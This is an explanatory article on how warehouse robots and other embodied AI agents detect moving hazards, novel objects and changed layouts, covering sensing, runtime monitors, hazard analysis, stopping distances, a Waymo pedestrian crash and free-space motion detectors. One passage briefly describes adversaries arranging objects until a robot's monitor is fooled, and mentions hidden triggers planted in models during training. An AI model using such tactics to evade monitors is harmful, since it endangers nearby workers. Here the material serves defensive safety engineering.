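# How robots and other embodied AI agents detect unexpected changes around them and respond safely

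## What an unexpected change is and how a robot comes to act on it

An embodied agent is an AI system that senses a physical or simulated space and acts in it through a body, such as a wheeled robot with an arm or a driverless car. It works from a plan based on information that goes out of date as people walk about, other machines move goods, and objects turn up that the designers never listed. Researchers who study unexpected change in robotics examine how an agent can detect when its surroundings no longer match its plan's assumptions, judge whether the mismatch makes its next action dangerous, and respond in time. Their work comes from robot mapping, computer vision, machine learning and safety engineering, fields that developed largely separately and use different words for overlapping ideas.

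A warehouse robot, a mobile base with an arm, is on its way to fetch a crate it has fetched many times before. Four things have changed since its last trip. A forklift is crossing its path, someone on the night shift has pushed a pallet half a metre into the aisle, and a loose sheet of plastic wrap lies on the floor. The crate also now supports a heavier box, which will fall if the robot pulls the crate out in the usual way.

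The forklift is a moving hazard, meaning anything moving while the agent is observing that could collide with the agent or be harmed by it. A person on foot is also a moving hazard. The pallet is a semi-static change, meaning a lasting change that happened while the agent was not looking. *POV-SLAM* (2023), a paper on robot mapping, uses nearly the same examples, a forklift driving through a factory and pallets that change position over time. Neither the forklift nor the pallet is part of the building's fixed structure, the walls and racks that an agent can expect to stay put.

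Plastic wrap is common in warehouses, but here it is a novel object because the robot's object detector, a program that finds and names objects in images, has no label for it. Most detectors can report only the classes on a fixed list, called the closed label set, and any object outside that list is novel to them. The detector has labels for both the box and the crate, so neither is novel, but the relation between them has changed.

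| Change | Warehouse example | What the sensors pick up | Assumption it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving hazard | Forklift crossing the aisle | An object whose position shifts from one frame or scan to the next | The path stays clear between planning and driving |
| Semi-static change | Pallet moved overnight | No movement, but readings that disagree with the stored map | The map from the last visit still describes the room |
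| Novel object | Plastic wrap on the floor | Glare and creases in the image, gaps or bare floor in the distance readings, and a wrong label or none | Every object that matters has a label |
| Changed relation between known objects | Heavier box on the crate | Familiar objects, correctly labelled, in a different arrangement | The usual action on the usual object has the usual result |

Whether something counts as a moving hazard or a semi-static change depends on when the agent looks. The pallet was a moving hazard for any robot that shared the aisle with it at two in the morning, but it is a semi-static change for a robot that spent the night on its charger. *Where Did I Leave My Glasses?* (2025), a paper on robot exploration, notes that semi-static changes show up only at discrete times, such as when a robot revisits a place, which limits methods that rely on seeing the change happen across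 consecutive frames. *A Review Of Robotic World Models For Dynamic Environments* (2026) makes a related distinction between "moving" and "movable". A parked forklift is still but movable, so a robot that records it as fixed structure will have a wrong map once the forklift is driven away.

### From sensor readings to motion

An ordinary colour camera records light and gives no distances. A depth camera adds them, pixel by pixel. Many depth cameras do this by comparing two images from lenses a known distance apart: a nearby point shifts more between the two images than a distant one does, and the depth follows from

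Z = f × B / d

where Z is the depth along the camera's optical axis, f the focal length in pixels, B the distance between the lenses and d the shift in pixels, which engineers call the disparity. Suppose f is 600 pixels and B is 5 cm. A disparity of 10 pixels then puts the pallet 3 m away, and a disparity of 9 pixels puts it at 3.33 m. An error of one pixel at that distance is already two thirds of the pallet's overnight shift.

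LiDAR (light detection and ranging) measures distance with laser light, and many devices do this by sending out pulses and timing the echoes. The range along the beam is r = c × Δt / 2, where c is the speed of light and Δt is the round-trip time, so an echo from a rack 10 m away arrives after about 67 billionths of a second. The echo also shows that the space between the sensor and the rack was empty, because the beam passed through it. This is called free-space evidence, and it can show that an object on the map is no longer there.

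Depth cameras and LiDAR can both miss a sheet of plastic wrap lying on concrete. *Physical AI*, a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), lists transparent and mirror-like surfaces as a weakness of depth cameras that project a light pattern, and surfaces that return little light as a weakness of LiDAR. A beam may pass through the plastic and reflect off the concrete underneath, in which case the robot records evidence that the spot is empty even though the plastic is there.

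The robot uses its readings to build a map, a stored description of where surfaces and objects are, while estimating its own position and orientation. Each task depends on the other, so the robot does both at once, a process called simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM). *Where Did I Leave My Glasses?* points out that SLAM systems commonly assume a static world. The assumption is convenient because the robot can work out its position from landmarks that stay put. But if a pallet is moved, the map is wrong about the pallet, and a robot that uses the pallet as a landmark may also misjudge its own position.

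Alongside the map, the detector provides detections, each with a label, a location in the image and usually a confidence score. Open-vocabulary detection replaces the fixed list of labels with free text, so an engineer can have the system look for a plastic sheet without retraining it, though someone still has to think of what to look for. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, can also describe what is odd about a scene.

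The map and detections feed into the policy, the learned or programmed rule that turns what the agent observes into its next action. A programmed policy may consist of a planner that computes a route through the free space on the map and a controller that converts the route into wheel speeds. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that takes camera images and an instruction, such as to fetch the crate, and outputs robot actions directly, often with no map or list of detections for an engineer to inspect. If the robot steers into the pallet, engineers can trace a programmed planner's mistake to an out-of-date map entry, but they have much less evidence to explain a VLA's mistake.

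These steps run at several speeds at once. Zhang and colleagues give minutes or hours for allocating tasks, seconds for policies and milliseconds for motor commands. They note that fast reactions, such as tightening the grip on a slipping object, may bypass the model of the world. After each action, the sensors take new readings and the cycle repeats. A correct reading can still come too late if the forklift appears in the data only when the robot no longer has room to stop.

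A mistake at one stage also affects the stages after it. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, describes how a misclassified object leads to flawed reasoning, unsafe plans and dangerous actions. If the detector labels the plastic wrap as a floor marking, the robot will still drive over the sheet and wind it round an axle, even if every later stage works as designed.

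### Where a monitor and a fallback attach

Engineers therefore add a monitor, a component that watches the scene, the inputs or the policy while the agent runs and raises an alarm. The alarm triggers a fallback, a safer behaviour such as slowing down, stopping, retreating or asking a person for help. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a typical arrangement. The normal control system runs the robot, and the monitor intervenes only when a failure is imminent. The robot then plans a trajectory to a recovery set, a group of states that keeps it clear of the hazard.

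In safety engineering, monitors traditionally check whether a system follows explicit rules. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as well established where engineers can measure the state of the system and write down the hazards beforehand. One such rule might be that a robot arm must stay still while anyone is within a metre of it. The approach is hard to apply to camera images, because for complex vision tasks there is no method simpler than a neural network to check the network's output against. Monitors for learned components look for statistical signs of trouble instead.

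Monitors can attach at several points. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) reports that guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes the model's input, its output and its internal representation of the situation. On the warehouse robot, an input monitor might compare camera images with the training images, while an output monitor might look for commands that change erratically from one moment to the next. A monitor on the internal representation would check whether the features the model normally relies on for a grasp are present. Comparing the latest scan with the stored map is also a form of monitoring, but it checks the scene rather than the model.

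The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which a system ought to work. For this robot, these might be a level indoor floor with the lights on and forklifts below a certain speed. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike the data from which the model learned. An input can be OOD even within the ODD, because the training data may not cover everything the ODD allows. For example, plastic wrap on a level, well-lit floor is within the ODD, but it is OOD if no training image showed any. Dario and colleagues distinguish two ways an input can be OOD. In a covariate shift, new lighting or a different sensor changes how a familiar scene looks. In a semantic shift, the content itself is new, such as an unknown object class, a new attribute of a known one or an atypical interaction between objects.

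A situation can be outside the ODD or OOD without being dangerous. For example, a robot that leaves its ODD when the lights fail may just work less well. Dario and colleagues, citing earlier work by Guerin and others, add that a model may handle some OOD inputs and fail on others that closely resemble its training data. If the training images include many crates with boxes on top, as is common in warehouses, the stacked crate is inside both the ODD and the training distribution, so it passes both checks even though the box is about to fall.

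A monitor raises a false alarm when it signals danger and there is none, and it makes a miss when it fails to signal a real danger. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless situations that trigger an alarm, and the miss rate is the share of dangerous situations that don't. Because both errors are defined by danger rather than by change, a monitor can detect a change correctly and still raise a false alarm. This happens, for example, if a robot halts because the night shift left a second pallet in an empty bay, far from any route.

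### Change, novelty and danger

A change is a difference between the current world and the agent's record of it. Novelty is a mismatch with what the model learned or what its labels cover, and danger is the prospect of harm. Because goods are moved around in a warehouse, a robot there will find some change on nearly every trip, and nearly all of it will be harmless.

In *Hazard or Anomaly?*, Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues (2026) follow OSHA, the American workplace-safety authority, in defining a hazard as a source of potential physical harm under normal interaction. They define an anomaly as a violation of expected spatial, functional or contextual relations, which need not imply danger. They labeled each of 610 images yes or no for each property, giving four possible cases. In the warehouse, a crate in its usual bay is neither hazardous nor anomalous, a broom lying flat on an unused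 shelf is only anomalous, the forklift is only hazardous, and plastic wrap in front of its wheels is both. The distinction is not always clear, even to people. The researchers disagreed about some displaced objects and dropped the images on which they could not agree after discussion.

Whether a scene is dangerous depends on what the robot is about to do there, so a robot's designer needs more than a label for the whole scene. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) treats safety as a function of the state of the environment and the agent's intended action. Let D(s, a) equal 1 if action a in scene s leads to harm, and 0 if it does not. With the box on the crate, D(s, drive past) = 0 and D(s, pull the crate out) = 1. Before the box arrived, both values were 0.

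Familiar objects in an unusual relation to each other also cause problems on the road. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a car whose display showed a stream of traffic lights passing through the vehicle. The lights were real but inactive, and a truck was carrying them. The detector had therefore classified them correctly, and the failure occurred because they were on a moving truck.

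Some designers have nonetheless treated anything new as dangerous, which is sensible for certain jobs. *Sensing Anomalies as Potential Hazards* (2021) considers a robot that explores alone, sometimes over several kilometres, without a link to its operators. The designers have no model of what the hazards look like, and in a crash they would lose the robot and any record of what destroyed it. The robot can therefore abort when its sensor data is unusual and return to its entry point. Operators then inspect the anomaly and, if it is harmless, set the system to ignore it in future. A warehouse robot that followed the same rule would be stopped much of the time. It might also pull a crate out from under a box if it had only ever seen crates and boxes, because it would detect nothing unusual.

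Any of these changes may be accidental or deliberate. A worker in a hurry might set a box on the nearest crate, and a person with a grudge might do the same because he knows which crate the robot will pull. An attacker needs only access to the room to rearrange it, and the experiments on robot policies in *EnvTrap* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) start from that premise. The sensor readings are identical whether the change is accidental or deliberate. A year of incident logs gives some idea of how often boxes end up on crates by chance, but a person who wants the robot to fail can keep trying layouts until one gets past the monitor. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn that defences against unfamiliar data do not necessarily protect against an adversary who adapts. Attackers can also interfere with the machine or its signals, and Li and colleagues catalogue many such methods, from jamming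 sensors to planting hidden triggers in a model during training. Putting a box on a crate requires no such interference, and the sensor readings remain accurate.

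## Deciding which changes must be noticed and how soon

A warehouse robot encounters too many changes to stop for each one, so its designers must decide in advance which ones could make a normal action harmful. Engineers call this hazard analysis. The designers must also decide how soon the robot has to notice each of these changes.

### Writing the hazard list

Carmakers have a standard for this, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, for example because the software cannot perceive its surroundings correctly. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers broken parts and programming faults. ISO 21448 applies only to series-production road vehicles, but designers of warehouse robots can borrow its method. The method suits them well because a robot that pulls the crate out from under the heavier box may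 have no fault anywhere.

The method is based on the triggering condition, a specific condition in a scenario that activates a weakness already in the design and so sets off a reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. The weakness may lie in the specification (nobody required the robot to check what is resting on a crate) or in performance (the depth camera cannot pick up clear plastic). Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, give a road example of both. A truck ahead has plates of ice on top. The car's sensors can barely observe the load, so the car does not adjust its distance. If the ice falls, the evasive manoeuvre in the car's specification is inadequate. Putze and colleagues stress that omissions, such as not adjusting speed or distance, make up a large share of hazardous behaviour, which an analyst who lists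 only wrong movements will miss.

They also found that ISO 21448 never defines "hazardous behaviour", and that the terms needed to explain it already depend on it. They propose starting from harm to people and building the other definitions on that. A revision of the standard was at the working-draft stage in July 2026. In the meantime, engineers can tie the term to something measurable, as *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) does for simulated runs. It counts a scenario as a triggering condition if, at any moment of the run, the scenario exposes a weakness that makes g < 0, where g stands for a safety guarantee such as minimum clearance. For the warehouse robot, g could be the distance to the nearest person minus 0.3 m.

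The operational design domain (ODD) determines which changes belong on the list. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes the order of work as defining the ODD, identifying triggering conditions, and then turning those conditions into scenarios and concrete tests. A robot that works only indoors doesn't need an entry for snow, but it does need one for low sun through an open loading door. An operator can shorten the list by narrowing the ODD, and sometimes a regulator narrows it later. In November 2026, California ordered the robotaxi company Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways after encounters with construction zones, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

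Analysts use guide words to find entries they would not think of unaided. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026), a study of driverless vehicles in a depot, examines each function under four of them: loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, and intermittent. The same guide words could also be applied to a robot's function "detect people in the aisle". Under "less than intended", the robot does not detect a person until they are 3 m away. Under "more than intended", it mistakes a pallet for a person and stops in front of a forklift. Under "intermittent", it loses track of a person each time they pass behind a rack upright.

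Guide words work less well for the box on the crate, since every function of the robot may perform as intended. In systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), an analyst lists the commands a system can issue and works out when each would be unsafe. An analyst who considers "pull the crate out" has a fair chance of asking what might be on top of it. ISO 21448 names STPA as one way to find triggering conditions, and *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) applies it to an autonomous vehicle.

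A short list for the warehouse robot could look like this:

| Triggering condition | Weakness it activates | Action that becomes harmful | Deadline for noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person or forklift enters the aisle | Late or intermittent detection | Driving on | While the robot still has room to stop, allowing for the other party's motion |
| Pallet pushed into the aisle overnight | Map out of date | Driving the stored route | While the robot still has room to stop |
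| Plastic wrap on the floor | No label, weak depth readings | Driving over it | While the robot still has room to stop |
| Heavier box on the crate | No check of what rests on the load | Pulling the crate out | Before the arm pulls |
| Rack end hides a person | Line of sight too short for the speed | Passing at full speed | Before reaching the rack end |
| Heavy load on a slippery floor | Braking weaker than the designers assumed | Driving at normal speed | Before setting off |

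The last row comes from *ARGOS* (2026), which includes instructions for auditing a robot's safety requirements. The auditor must consider not only collisions but also secondary risks, such as inertia after an emergency stop or a dropped object, and rarer ones, such as sunlight blinding a sensor or the floor slipping under a heavy load. The auditor must also check every requirement against the robot's actual sensors. For example, a robot whose sensors reach 6 m cannot meet a requirement to react to people at 10 m.

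A completed table can still be a poor analysis. In *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment* (2025), one row covers contact with a worker because of the robot's strength and speed, and lists the possible damage as "Robot damaged". The remedy, a slower robot, is sensible, but the row doesn't state how badly the worker might be hurt.

### What no list can cover

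*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) describes how ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four classes, by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The aim is to shrink the class of unknown, hazardous scenarios. Engineers can assess known scenarios one by one. For unknown ones, they have to show by statistical testing that the remaining risk is low enough, as *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that this approach assumes developers can make their specifications complete enough before deployment. That is a strong assumption for a public road, and it is unsafe to make for a warehouse where staff rearrange the goods every night.

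Combinations of conditions are one reason lists stay incomplete. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) adds one triggering condition to the ODD at a time in its first round, because this makes the cause of a hazard easier to identify. But conditions often occur together. Suppose a robot encounters plastic wrap on the floor on one trip in 100 and a worker on foot in the aisle on one trip in 10. If the two were independent, the robot would encounter both on one trip in 1,000. But they are related, because wrap falls when people unwrap pallets. If a worker is present on half of the trips with wrap, the robot encounters both on one trip in 200.

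The number of possible relations between objects grows even faster. A warehouse with 200 kinds of object has 39,800 ways to put one kind on top of a different kind, even ignoring weight and balance. No analyst will list them all. An entry such as "anything resting on the load" covers them, but the robot must then work out what is resting on what and whether it matters. ISO 21448 also excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse, so a team worried about a worker arranging boxes to make the robot fail needs a separate analysis.

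### How far ahead the robot must detect a person

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) gives, as one example of a weakness, an object detector whose range is too short for the operational design domain (ODD). The range needed depends on the robot's speed, reaction time and brakes, and on what the other party does in the meantime.

Let the robot drive at speed v, react after time t and brake at a constant deceleration a. It covers v × t before the brakes act and v² / 2a while they slow it down, and the whole process takes t + v / a. A person walking towards it at speed w keeps closing the gap all that time. With a margin m, the robot must detect the person at a distance of at least

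D = v × t + v² / 2a + w × (t + v / a) + m

A robot travelling at 1.5 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking of 1 m/s², moves 0.75 m while reacting and about 1.13 m while braking. It stops after 2 seconds, in which a person approaching at 1.6 m/s walks 3.2 m. With a margin of 0.3 m, the total is about 5.4 m, more than half of which is the distance the person walks. The table changes one value at a time.

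| Case | Robot reacting (m) | Robot braking (m) | Person walking or running (m) | Total with margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.75 | 1.13 | 3.2 | 5.4 |
| Reaction time 2 s | 3.0 | 1.13 | 5.6 | 10.0 |
| Reaction time 4 s | 6.0 | 1.13 | 8.8 | 16.2 |
| Braking 0.5 m/s² (slippery floor) | 0.75 | 2.25 | 5.6 | 8.9 |
| Robot speed 0.75 m/s | 0.38 | 0.28 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Person running at 3 m/s | 0.75 | 1.13 | 6.0 | 8.2 |

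Every extra second of reaction time adds v + w to the distance, here 3.1 m. The reaction time runs from when the person becomes visible to when the brakes act, so with a slow monitor it can be longer than the time needed to process one image. If a monitor takes 2 seconds per image and starts on a new image only when it has finished the last, a person who appears just after one image is captured won't be in the next one for almost 2 seconds, and the result takes 2 more. The designer should then use the row for 4 seconds.

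If the robot can see only 5.4 m ahead and its monitor reacts in 2 seconds, the formula limits it to about 0.49 m/s, a third of its normal speed. A VLM that needs seconds to answer is too slow to stop a robot travelling at 1.5 m/s for a person in an ordinary aisle. It could still check the crate, because the robot is standing in front of it and can wait. The pallet and the plastic wrap are less urgent than a person but more urgent than the crate. Because they don't walk towards the robot, it needs to detect them only about 2.2 m away with a reaction time of 0.5 s, or 4.4 m away with 2 s.

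Standards for industrial robots use nearly the same sum. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification of 2016 for robots that share space with people, gives the protective separation distance as

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The first three terms are the distance the person approaches, the distance the robot travels while reacting and the distance it travels while stopping. C is how far a body part can reach into the monitored zone before the sensor detects it, and the last two terms cover the uncertainty in the measured positions of the person and the robot. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated the material of ISO/TS 15066. The walking speed of 1.6 m/s comes from ISO 13855, the standard for placing protective sensors around machines, whose current edition dates from 2024.

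The warehouse calculation allows only 0.3 m for C, Z_d and Z_r combined. An arm is longer than that, and a laser scanner mounted near the floor may detect a worker's ankles when their hand is already much closer to the robot. The calculation also assumes that people approach at 1.6 m/s, but someone running would move faster.

### When the hazard is hidden

The formula gives the distance at which the robot must detect a person, but a parked truck or the end of a rack can hide the person until they are much closer. A crash in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 shows how much then depends on how fast the vehicle was already going. A driverless Waymo car struck a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school at about 8:30 a.m., and she reported minor injuries. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), she suddenly came out from behind a tall SUV, and the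 car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo also says that, in its own peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), confirms the 17 mph figure but gives no impact speed. Video showed five cars queuing at a stop sign. The girl got out of the fifth and crossed quickly in front of it, behind a stopped Chevrolet Suburban. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. The Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school.

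Waymo's comparison with a human driver covers what happened once the girl was visible. The comparison is plausible, though it rests on the company's own figures, but it does not settle whether a careful driver would have been doing 17 mph past a queue of cars outside a school at drop-off time. The road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), took up that question on 28 January. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) covers whether the car showed "appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children nearby. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes the regulator's questions, such as how the cars detect children and groups of children, but omits the answers. A Reuters report of 9 November, published in The Straits Times as *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), mentions the investigation but gives no outcome.

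At the 15 mph limit of the zone it had just left, Waymo's car might have stopped before reaching the girl. Constant braking over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by the same amount, whatever the starting speed. The car slowed from about 17 mph to about 6 mph before hitting her, so the square of its speed fell by 17² − 6² = 253. Braking equally hard from the same point, it would have stopped in time from any speed up to √253, or about 15.9 mph. This estimate is rough because both of Waymo's speeds are approximate and a slower car would have met the girl at a different moment of her run.

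In the warehouse, suppose a person can step out from behind a rack 2 m ahead of the robot, whose reaction time is again 0.5 s. If the person only crosses its path, the robot must stop within 1.7 m to keep its margin, which it can do from about 1.4 m/s, close to its normal speed. If the person turns and walks towards it, its maximum safe speed drops to about 0.39 m/s. With a reaction time of 2 s, no speed is low enough in this second case, because the person covers 3.2 m before the robot begins to brake.

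Driving the last 3 m before each rack end at 0.39 m/s instead of 1.5 m/s adds nearly 6 seconds, or almost two minutes on a trip past 20 rack ends. Few operators would accept that delay everywhere, but speeds can vary by zone. The depot analysis rates zones with restricted human access separately from those where pedestrians can walk freely. A warehouse can likewise run robots at full speed in aisles closed to people and slow them to about 0.4 m/s at blind rack ends where anyone may be on foot. The robot can also swing wide before a rack end, which lets it see round the corner sooner and so pass it faster.

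## Telling moving things from fixed surroundings

At its normal speed and with a reaction time of half a second, the warehouse robot must detect a walking person from about 5.4 m away but a pallet from only 2.2 m. It therefore has to determine which surrounding surfaces are moving, even when its detector cannot classify the object. One widely used method relies on free-space evidence: the robot records where it has seen empty space and treats anything that later appears there as a moving hazard.

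### The occupancy grid

An occupancy grid divides the space around the robot into cells and stores, for each cell, the probability p that something occupies it. The cells are squares in a flat map and small cubes, called voxels, in a 3D one. Most grids store p as log-odds:

ℓ = log(p / (1 − p))

The value is 0 when p is 0.5, positive when the cell is probably occupied and negative when it is probably empty. Log-odds are convenient because they turn Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds by the strength of each new piece of evidence, into addition. A LiDAR beam adds a negative amount to every cell it passes through and a positive amount to the cell where it ends. Cells behind that one stay the same because the beam carries no information about them.

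Suppose a hit adds 0.85 to a cell's log-odds of being occupied, and a pass subtracts 0.4. One hit raises the probability p that the cell is occupied from 0.5 to 0.70, and a second raises it to 0.85. At 10 scans a second, a pallet that stands in a cell for ten minutes adds 0.85 six thousand times. If someone then removes it, the log-odds take more than 21 minutes of empty readings to return to zero. Engineers therefore cap the value. With a cap of 3.5, it returns to zero within nine empty readings, or 0.9 seconds.

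Moving things still leave a trail of cells marked as occupied. If a person walking at 1.6 m/s fills each cell for three scans, the cell's occupancy value reaches 2.55, and it then takes seven empty readings to clear. About 1.1 m of floor behind the person therefore appears occupied, which can make an open route look blocked. *Memory-Aware Multi-Sensor Perception for Efficient and Safe Navigation in Dynamic Environments* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) removes the trail by tracking each moving obstacle and resetting the cells it has just left to the lowest allowed value.

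The robot can't tell a person from a rack upright using the grid alone, because both appear as occupied cells. It also needs to know how long each cell has been occupied or empty.

### The free-space rule

If a surface appears where the robot has recently seen empty space, something must have moved there. Schmid, Andersson and colleagues (2023), in *Dynablox*, built a real-time 3D detector on this rule, and later detectors took it as their model and their yardstick. The idea itself is older, and they credit an earlier system that applied it to flat, two-dimensional scans. Dynablox handles each new scan roughly as follows:

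1. It adds the scan to a map of 0.2 m voxels that stores the distance from each voxel to the nearest surface. A voxel counts as occupied if that distance is below 0.3 m or if a point from the current scan falls inside it.
2. It marks a voxel as free once the robot has observed the voxel and all its neighbours and none of them has been occupied for five scans, or half a second.
3. It labels new points as moving if they fall in a free voxel or right next to one.
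4. It joins touching voxels with moving points into clusters and discards clusters below a minimum size, which are probably noise.
5. It cancels the free mark of any voxel that stays occupied for too long, and of that voxel's neighbours.

Dynablox marks space as free conservatively, because a wall in space wrongly marked as free looks like a moving object on every scan. Such mistakes are easy to make with sparse data. Even with a 128-beam LiDAR, neighbouring beams are about 0.25 m apart vertically at a range of 20 m, so they can miss a voxel that contains a wall. Dynablox therefore keeps treating a voxel as occupied through gaps of two scans.

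Schmid and colleagues report an intersection over union (IoU) of 86% at 17 scans a second on a laptop-grade processor. IoU is the number of points correctly labelled as moving, divided by the number that are moving or labelled as moving, so both misses and false detections lower it. Because the rule does not use appearance, the system could detect swinging doors and rolling balls as well as people.

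### A person who walks in and stands still

*Robust Dynamic Object Detection in Cluttered Indoor Scenes via Learned Spatiotemporal Cues* (Rached, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler version of the rule in an indoor detector called STORM. STORM stores four values for each voxel: whether it is occupied now, how long it has been occupied, how long it has been empty, and whether it counts as free space. A voxel starts to count as free space once it has been empty for longer than a threshold τ_u, and stops once it has been occupied for longer than a threshold τ_o. If an occupied voxel still counts as free space, it contains something moving; otherwise it belongs to the fixed surroundings.

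Suppose the robot scans 10 times a second, τ_u is 5 scans and τ_o is 30 scans. The table shows one voxel in the aisle over time, starting when the robot first sees it.

| Time (s) | What happens | Count in scans | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–0.5 | Beams pass through | Empty for 1 to 5 | Not yet free |
| 0.6 | Beams pass through | Empty for 6 | Free |
| 2.0 | A person steps in | Occupied for 1 | Moving |
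| 2.1–4.9 | The person stands still | Occupied for 2 to 30 | Moving |
| 5.0 | The person is still there | Occupied for 31 | Fixed |
| 8.0 | The person walks off | Empty for 1 | Empty, not yet free |
| 8.5 | Beams pass through | Empty for 6 | Free |

The robot flags the person on the first scan, but after three seconds its map classes them as part of the fixed surroundings. It won't drive into them, because their voxels are still occupied. However, if the planner keeps the longer distance only for moving hazards, the robot may now come as close as 2.2 m, the distance it allows for a pallet. If the person then walks towards it, the next scan flags them again, but the robot needs 5.4 m and has at most 2.2 m.

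One remedy is to recognise people whether or not they move. In *MobileOcc*, Kim, Dumont and colleagues (2025) do this while building a dataset for robots in crowds. They run pedestrian detectors on the LiDAR scans and camera images and leave the points on pedestrians out of the static map. A robot could do the same while driving, but only for the kinds of object its detectors are trained to recognise.

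Each threshold is a compromise. If τ_u is too short, the robot marks a wall as free space after a few scans miss it, and the wall then appears to move. If τ_u is too long, the robot is slow to flag anything in space it has just begun to see, such as the aisle beyond the end of a rack. When a person is walking towards the robot, the distance between them shrinks by about 1.6 m during a half-second wait.

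With a short τ_o, the robot treats people who pause as fixed, and it can do the same with part of a long vehicle. If τ_o is three seconds and a truck 2 m long passes at 0.5 m/s, the voxels more than 1.5 m behind its front have been occupied for over three seconds, so the last half metre of the truck counts as fixed. With a long τ_o, the robot keeps flagging things as moving after they have stopped. For example, it treats a pallet that someone sets down in front of it as a moving hazard until τ_o has passed.

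Errors in the robot's own position also limit τ_o. If the estimated position drifts, the walls slide slowly through the map and enter free voxels. Schmid and colleagues set the equivalent threshold in Dynablox so that the map absorbs a drifting wall before it triggers an alarm:

τ_r = ν × h / r_max

Here ν is the voxel size, h is the number of scans per second and r_max is the fastest drift the designer expects. With 0.2 m voxels, 10 scans a second and a drift of up to 0.05 m/s, τ_r is 40 scans, or four seconds. If the drift could reach 0.1 m/s, τ_r drops to two seconds. Schmid and colleagues note that, as a trade-off, the detector may miss real objects that move more slowly than r_max.

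### Tests in a crowded room

Rached and colleagues tested STORM in a room 10 m square. They put a quadcopter carrying a LiDAR in the middle and had one to three people walk around it. The people wore hard hats with markers that a motion-capture system could track. Between runs, the team added tables and foam panels. They compared STORM with Dynablox and with LV-DOT, a detector that combines LiDAR with a colour and depth camera.

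The table gives recall, the share of true positions that each system detected to within 0.25 m.

| Static obstacles in the room | LV-DOT | Dynablox | STORM without its neural network | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| 16 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| 31 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Dynablox and STORM raised almost no false detections in these runs, with a precision (the share of detections that were correct) of at least 0.98, but both missed many positions. The paper reports that STORM's recall (the share of positions it detected) was 28.67% higher than Dynablox's. That is a relative gain, from 0.43 to 0.55, and STORM still missed 45% of the positions in the most crowded room. Some of these misses may have been unavoidable, because motion capture can locate a person whom the foam panels hide from the LiDAR.

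A robot scans the same person many times, but its misses come in runs, because a pillar that hides half of someone on one scan usually still hides them on the next. If each scan had an independent 45% chance of a miss, the robot would miss someone five times in a row less than 2% of the time, so the real chance is higher than that. Dynablox may miss a partly visible person because their cluster falls below its minimum size, and the check that removes noise can also remove someone walking close to a fixed object.

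STORM uses a neural network to make up for some of these losses. The network views the last three scans from above and marks the vertical columns where something moved. If the free-space rule loses an object that STORM was already tracking, STORM continues the track when the network marks motion nearby. Because the network relies on motion rather than object classes, it also works on things absent from its training data. When the researchers flew a second quadcopter in the empty room at up to 5 m/s, STORM had a recall of 0.74 and Dynablox 0.36. With 26 obstacles the gap was much smaller, with STORM at 0.39 and Dynablox at 0.32. LV-DOT never detected the quadcopter.

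### Collecting evidence for whole objects

Dynablox and STORM mark each voxel as either free or not, and one wrong mark can cause a string of errors. *GeLifish* (Stathoulopoulos and Nikolakopoulos, 2026) describes GeLiFiSH, a LiDAR filter that counts evidence for and against motion at each point. It keeps the last 30 scans as range images, which store the distance to the nearest surface in each direction. For every point in the new scan, it checks what the earlier scans recorded in the same place.

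An earlier scan counts as evidence that the space at a point was free if its beam went more than 0.5 m past the point. Let n be the number of these scans, and let a be the number of scans whose beam either went past the point or hit the same surface. Scans blocked by something nearer are left out of both counts. The point becomes a seed, a first sign of a moving object, if n is at least 2, n / a is at least 0.55 and the point is at least 0.3 m above the ground. For a point at least that high, if a is 20 and n is 12, the ratio is 0.6 and the point is a seed. If n is 10, the ratio is 0.5 and the point is not a seed.

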